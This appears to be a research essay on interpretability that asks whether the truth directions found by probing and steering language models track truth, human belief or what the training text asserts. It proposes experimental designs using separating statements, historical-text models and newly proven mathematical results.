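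The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97 and lay near the point where λ equals the average variance within the groups (λ = 1 in the city example), but they steered poorly. At equal disturbance, the direction at that point had 21% of the mean difference's effect in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. No direction in the family steered clearly better than the mean difference. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers and added the sentiment of reviews as a second concept. The best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

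Most of this would follow if only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affected the answer. The probes' cosine similarity with the mean difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit on disturbance allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Multiplying these two numbers for each model gives predicted effects of 38% in Llama and 33% in both Qwen and Gemma. The prediction is too high for Llama and much too low for Gemma, but the predicted shape of the curve fits well in all three models.

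The size of the gap depends on the prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same prompt format for probing and steering, the probe in Gemma steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The results are also limited to TruthfulQA, which they used both to find and to test the truthfulness directions, and a change in relative log probability need not change the model's answer.

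These results undermine the assumption that one direction both encodes truth and causes the answer. A probe's accuracy is poor evidence of what a different vector represents, even if steering along that vector flips answers. Nor do large flips from steering along a mean difference show that the model uses the information an accurate probe detects. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch, in which directions that detect a concept can suppress it when researchers steer along them to promote it.

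But the model may still have a single variable for truth. In the city example, truth affects only the first number, yet the right push is (2, 0) and the best direction for reading the variable is (1, −1). One variable can therefore have different vectors for changing it and for reading it. Sadeghi and Becker cite a general result that relates two such vectors. Multiplying the ideal discriminant by the overall covariance of the activations gives the mean difference, up to a scale factor. The fourth premise needs to refer to a variable that the model reads and writes in different ways, and it remains open whether that variable is truth.

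### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation should meet before we call it a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | What flips contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs | nothing |
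| Coherence | It is consistent across rephrasings, negations and combinations of statements | nothing, unless researchers also check related statements |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across topics | some evidence, if the direction comes from another topic |
| Use | The model uses it, in the way one would use a belief, to decide what to output | direct but narrow evidence |

Flipped answers mainly test whether a model uses a representation, and Herrmann and Levinstein count Marks and Tegmark's experiment as evidence of such use. They also explain why use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar or board games. If researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because what a system does with a belief also depends on its goals. An honest speaker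 and a liar both use their knowledge of where Chicago is, but they will give different answers.

They suggest a broader test. In their hypothetical example, a user wants to save money and has found two similar record players, one for $50 and one for $75. If researchers push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", the model might recommend the $75 one "because it is cheaper". This would be better evidence than an answer of FALSE, because the model would have to combine the altered belief with the user's goal and the prices.

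Steering could test coherence in a similar way. If a push makes the model accept "The city of Chicago is in Canada", the model should reject "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" without a second push. Logic alone determines that answer, so the test doesn't require listing everything else that would change if Chicago were in Canada.

Meeting all four standards would make a strong case that a model has something like beliefs, but it probably wouldn't show whether the model has beliefs about the world or represents what other people believe. A direction that represents expert consensus could also meet all four. Accuracy tests need settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that on such facts "accepted by the scientific community" coincides with truth. They also list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that can pass a test of coherence. Uniformity doesn't rule out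 consensus either, because experts have views on every topic that researchers normally test. Using what experts think would also help a model predict what people write, which is what it is trained to do.

Checking for coherence can help distinguish a direction for truth from one for popular belief. If 60% of people accept one claim and 60% accept another, as few as 20% may accept both. A direction for majority opinion could then mark each claim as true but their combination as false, which a direction for truth should never do. Simple statements like "Paris is in France and Toronto is in Canada" can't reveal this difference, because nearly everyone accepts both halves. A direction for what one typical expert thinks would also be harder to distinguish from truth this way, because it would be about as coherent as that expert.

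A more promising test is whether the model uses the steered claim in a task whose result doesn't depend on what people believe, such as writing a program that will either run or crash. Suppose researchers steer a model on a claim about how some function behaves. If the model then changes only its account of what programmers believe, the direction seems to represent other people's beliefs. If it writes different code, the direction seems more likely to represent the model's own belief. But a model that imitates programmers might also write the code that people with that belief would write, so the test works best on claims that programmers generally get wrong.

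## Statements that would tell the three views apart

A separating statement is one on which truth, human belief and what text asserts do not all agree, such as a claim that programmers generally get wrong. These three yes-or-no properties can combine in eight ways. In the table, "believed" means that most people with a view accepted the statement when the model was trained, or most experts if only experts have a view. "Asserted" means that most training documents on the subject state it as fact.

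| True? | Believed? | Asserted? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | "Chicago is in the United States." |
| yes | yes | no | "A grand piano is heavier than a teaspoon." |
| yes | no | yes | "The Great Wall of China is too narrow to see from the Moon." |
| yes | no | no | "Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false" (model trained before May 2026) |
| no | yes | yes | "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" (model trained on 19th-century text) |
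| no | yes | no | "Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is true" (model trained before May 2026) |
| no | no | yes | "Cakes bake best at 450°F" (model trained on invented documents) |
| no | no | no | "Chicago is in Canada." |

In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit-distance problem of how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed for nearly 80 years that the best arrangements look roughly like square grids. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026.

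Two of the rows are almost empty. One is for truths that nobody believes or asserts. Whoever labels such a statement has to know that it is true, so at least one person believes it and has probably written it down. The only candidates are calculations that nobody has done and discoveries made after the model's training. The other row is for falsehoods that people believe but don't assert, which are rare because people write down most of what they believe. Conjectures are an exception, since a careful paper says that mathematicians expect a conjecture to hold without stating it as a fact.

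The row for truths that text asserts but people reject is useful only if "believed" means believed by the general public. If it means expert consensus, that row is nearly empty too, because experts write most of the text that corrects popular misconceptions. Researchers can fill the row for claims that only text supports by training a model on invented documents, as Kumar and colleagues did.

As in TruthfulQA, negation can reveal a statement's label, so some of the false statements should contain negation too. When Namjoo and colleagues had language models write false answers containing negations, they had to warn the models against denials such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon", which are true.

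### A worked design

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers find a truth direction from plain statements and scale the scores so that plain false statements average 0 and plain true ones average 1. Suppose also that the model answers TRUE whenever the score is above 0.5, and that steering raises or lowers the score by 0.8. The model's answer to a statement that starts at 0 then flips only when steering raises the score, and its answer to one that starts at 1 flips only when steering lowers it.

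| Statements | World reading | Belief reading | Text reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true | 1, flips down | 1, flips down | 1, flips down |
| Plain false | 0, flips up | 0, flips up | 0, flips up |
| True, but rejected and denied in text | 1, flips down | 0, flips up | 0, flips up |
| Believed, but false and denied in text | 0, flips up | 1, flips down | 0, flips up |
| Asserted, but false and rejected | 0, flips up | 0, flips up | 1, flips down |

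Researchers normally test the first two rows, where the three readings make the same predictions. In each of the other rows, one reading's prediction differs from the other two. The belief reading predicts a score near 0.5 instead of 0 if people have no view on a statement, and the text reading does the same if text doesn't mention it.

Real scores would probably be mixed. If the last three rows scored 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the direction would mostly follow truth, with smaller contributions from belief and text. A false claim that people believe and text asserts would test these contributions, because it should score 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

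The flips in this table add little information beyond the scores, because the starting score determines which push can work. They become more informative if the model is also asked whether many people believe the statement. For example, a well-informed model labels the myth that carrots dramatically improve night vision as false, and answers yes when asked whether many people believe it. If the direction represents truth, an upward push should change the label to true without changing the second answer. If it represents popular belief, a downward push should change the second answer to no.

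Researchers should also ask about the opposite of each claim. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a mean-difference direction intended to make a model less sycophantic and found that it also reduced agreement with correct factual statements, including that the Earth is round, by 20%. The direction seems to have represented disagreement in general, which tests on false claims alone would have missed.

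### Truths that anyone can compute

Labels from calculation don't depend on testimony, and a researcher can easily produce calculations that nobody has written down. Poulis and colleagues tested how truth directions cope with statements that take more and more steps to verify. They used two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and nine tasks:

| Task | Example | Layers where truth becomes readable |
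|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | early to middle |
| Negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | early to middle |
| Count over 2 cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | early to middle |
| Count over 5 cities | exactly 2 of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany | late |
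| Two counts over 6 cities | exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece | late |
| One operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | late |
| Two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." | late |
| Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | late |

The false equations are off by 1 to 10, so they are not obviously wrong. The counting labels still depend on a gazetteer for each city's location, but the counts are new.

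In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for single facts were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. A probe for single sums had an AUC of only about 0.65 at layer 12. The count over two cities followed the pattern of the factual tasks, probably because the model can check the two cities separately without counting.

At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts transferred well to negated facts, pairs of facts and the count over two cities, but did much worse on longer counts. Training on the harder two-city count didn't solve this, since that probe had an AUC of 0.57 on the count over five. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities, and hardly fell further with four or five. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did considerably worse on two and worse still on three, and a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

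Asking in the prompt whether the statement was correct helped with some of this. Probes trained on single sums then had an average AUC of 1.0 on the three simplest factual tasks, and probes trained on two operations reached 0.96. The longer counts remained hard. For simple facts, the truth direction found with this instruction was also almost perpendicular to the one found without it, so researchers who compare separating statements with plain ones need to use the same prompt for both.

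Almost no document contains these pairs of facts, so, like the hard additions in Bob's prompts, they are evidence against the view that a truth direction records only sentences from the training text. The number of steps seems to matter more than whether anyone has written the sentence before. But each half of a pair does appear in text, so a direction could still combine what has been written about each city.

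Poulis and colleagues did not steer the models or compare the probes with the models' answers. They note that harder statements are longer, which may explain part of the decline.

### Models that have read only old text

A model trained on old text learns from sources that deny some things we now know. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and modern publishers' details. They taught the model to follow instructions using answers built almost entirely from the words of pre-1913 documents.

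They then ran two tests for leakage, meaning later information that had slipped into the training text. The first measures how much a description of an event surprises the model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description and year) / length in bytes

P is the probability that the model gives to the text. The base model's average surprise was 1.235 bits per byte for events up to the cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. This 30% increase is consistent with a real cutoff but doesn't prove one. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff. It reports that surprise at later events, measured relative to a modern model, also rose by 9% in an older-style model whose training collection included the history book used for the test.

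In the second test, the model has to say what it knows about an event and when it happened. After instruction training, the best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some other correct information for 0.1% of 1,168 later events. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to series that began before 1913 and continued afterwards. The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 appears in a series on mineral resources that started in 1882, and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 appears in a journal of Congress that started in 1789. The library's records sometimes give the year a series began instead of the year a volume appeared.

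*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931. It also provides a ready-made comparison, a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation but trained on web text. Talkie's training data has more leakage from after its cutoff, since the model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

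Researchers could use facts that both models get right to find a truth direction in talkie and another in its twin, then score a statement such as "The continents move", which is true but which most geologists rejected in 1930. A low score in talkie and a high one in its twin would show that the direction depends on the training text. All three readings are compatible with that result, since talkie's sources were mistaken. A high score in talkie would be more informative, because only the world reading predicts it, and only for a model that reasons well enough. Talkie's sources also describe matching coastlines and fossils, from which the model might have drawn a better conclusion than the geologists did.

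Levine and colleagues mention an even harder test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Present models are far from that. TypewriterLM answers 43% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern Qwen model. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Levine and colleagues looked for a truth direction.

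Historical models are less useful for separating belief from text, because most of what we know about people's beliefs in 1913 also comes from text. In *Chronologic*, a benchmark for how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that a model of old texts may not be a model of their writers' minds. Surviving documents are a biased sample of what people thought.

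### Facts settled after training

Statements about events after a model's training avoid the need to train a new model, but it is hard to establish what an existing model was trained on. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used answers about news from xAI's Grok-4 to estimate that the model's training data ran until late 2024, while the model's own answer was November 2023. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers needed events that their model had not learned about, and had to drop 12 of 20 candidates. Even for the other eight, the model could often judge invented claims from general knowledge. It reported having no basis for a judgement on 55 to 63% of the claims about four of the events, but on only 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum, which was already the subject of many conspiracy theories.

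Unpredictable events are a weak test because all three views predict a score near 0.5 when nobody could have known the outcome. Outcomes that people wrongly expected are only slightly better tests. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie describes a second world war as unlikely. A high score for "There will be no second world war" could represent the model's own forecast, the hopes of people in 1930, or what newspapers wrote.

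Mathematics is more promising, because a theorem follows from facts the model may already have. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that move points around in space. It says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always move the points back. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that the two-dimensional case is still open. The counterexample in three dimensions moves (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates:

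- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the function maps (0, 0, −1), (½, −3, 26) and (−½, 3, 26) all to (−1, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by substitution, without trusting a mathematician or a reference work.

Such results supply truths that experts did not accept when the model was trained, which the evidence on expert consensus has lacked. A model from early 2026 was trained on text describing the conjecture as famous and unproved, and on many papers that prove special cases. Researchers could give it the formula and the three points, without saying what they are for, and see whether the score of "The Jacobian conjecture is true in three dimensions" falls. The prompt would not state that the conjecture is false, so the model would have to work this out.

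There are few famous cases like this, but proof checkers could provide labels for many obscure ones. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof of a statement written in its formal language only if every step is valid. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes two limits. First, Lean certifies only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that it means the same as the English sentence. Second, a failed proof doesn't show that the statement is false, so a statement should be labelled "false" only if Lean accepts a proof of its negation. No published study of truth directions seems to use such labels yet.

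### Not knowing the fact

The main obstacle to all these tests is the model's ignorance. If a probe gives a low or middling score to a truth that people reject, the direction may represent belief, or the model may not know the fact. Under the strict criterion above, the best version of TypewriterLM knew only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, although its training text covers those years. Vicidomini found that true and false statements overlap along the truth direction when a small model doesn't know the facts.

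In the invented design, true statements that people reject scored 0.7 on a direction that mostly follows truth. Suppose the model knows only 60% of these statements, and truth contributes half as much to the score for the rest. The average score is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.56. A direction that gives less weight to truth could produce the same average in a model that knows every statement.

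One control is to ask the model separately about the facts that a statement depends on. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) did this for questions with two candidate answers. One version of Claude knew both deciding facts for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong answer on 19% of those. Not knowing either fact explained at most 5.5% of the errors. A model can therefore know the relevant facts and fail to combine them, which would also lower a probe's score.

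A wrong or missing answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, though. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions that a model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts, even though a probe on its activations ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

A better control is to train a second probe on the separating statements themselves, with their true labels, and test it on statements about different subjects. If this probe succeeds where the original direction fails, the activations contain information about truth that the original direction misses. If both fail, the result isn't evidence about belief. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, the probe trained on two-city counts had an AUC of 0.57 on five-city counts, but a probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82, so a lack of truth information in the activations can't explain most of the failure. Because the second probe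 might succeed by using surface cues, its test statements need to differ from its training statements.

A low score for a myth is evidence against the belief reading only if the model has learned that many people believe the myth, so researchers also need to check this.

### Has anyone steered on such statements?

No study seems to have found a truth direction using plain statements and then steered along it on real-world statements where truth, belief and text disagree. The closest tests steer on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions. But researchers usually find the direction on TruthfulQA too, as in *IDEEA* (2026), so it may capture a tendency to contradict popular claims or to sound like a correction. The small steering experiment on models that make mistakes for Bob separates truth from one speaker's answers, but not from what people in general believe.

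Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ran the closest experiment on belief and reality in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models short stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is or what colour it really is. They copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into another, rather than adding a direction.

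One part holds the colour, and a version of it found using only questions about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with 87 to 95% of its normal effect. A different part, at the end of the question, determines whether the model reports the belief or the reality. Copying that part from another prompt switched the answer between belief and reality in every test case, without bringing over the other prompt's colour. In OLMo, deleting the part that selects beliefs cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%.

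If models handle real-world claims in a similar way, the view that steering results seem to support could depend on where researchers steer. Steering at the end of a statement might change something the model uses both to say what is true and to say what people believe, while steering at the question might only switch between the two. But "reality" in these prompts is defined by the text, and the copied part holds a colour rather than a judgement of true or false. In the same experiment on the myth about carrots, the model would have to use what it learned in training, and researchers would need to steer at each place in turn and ask both questions each time.
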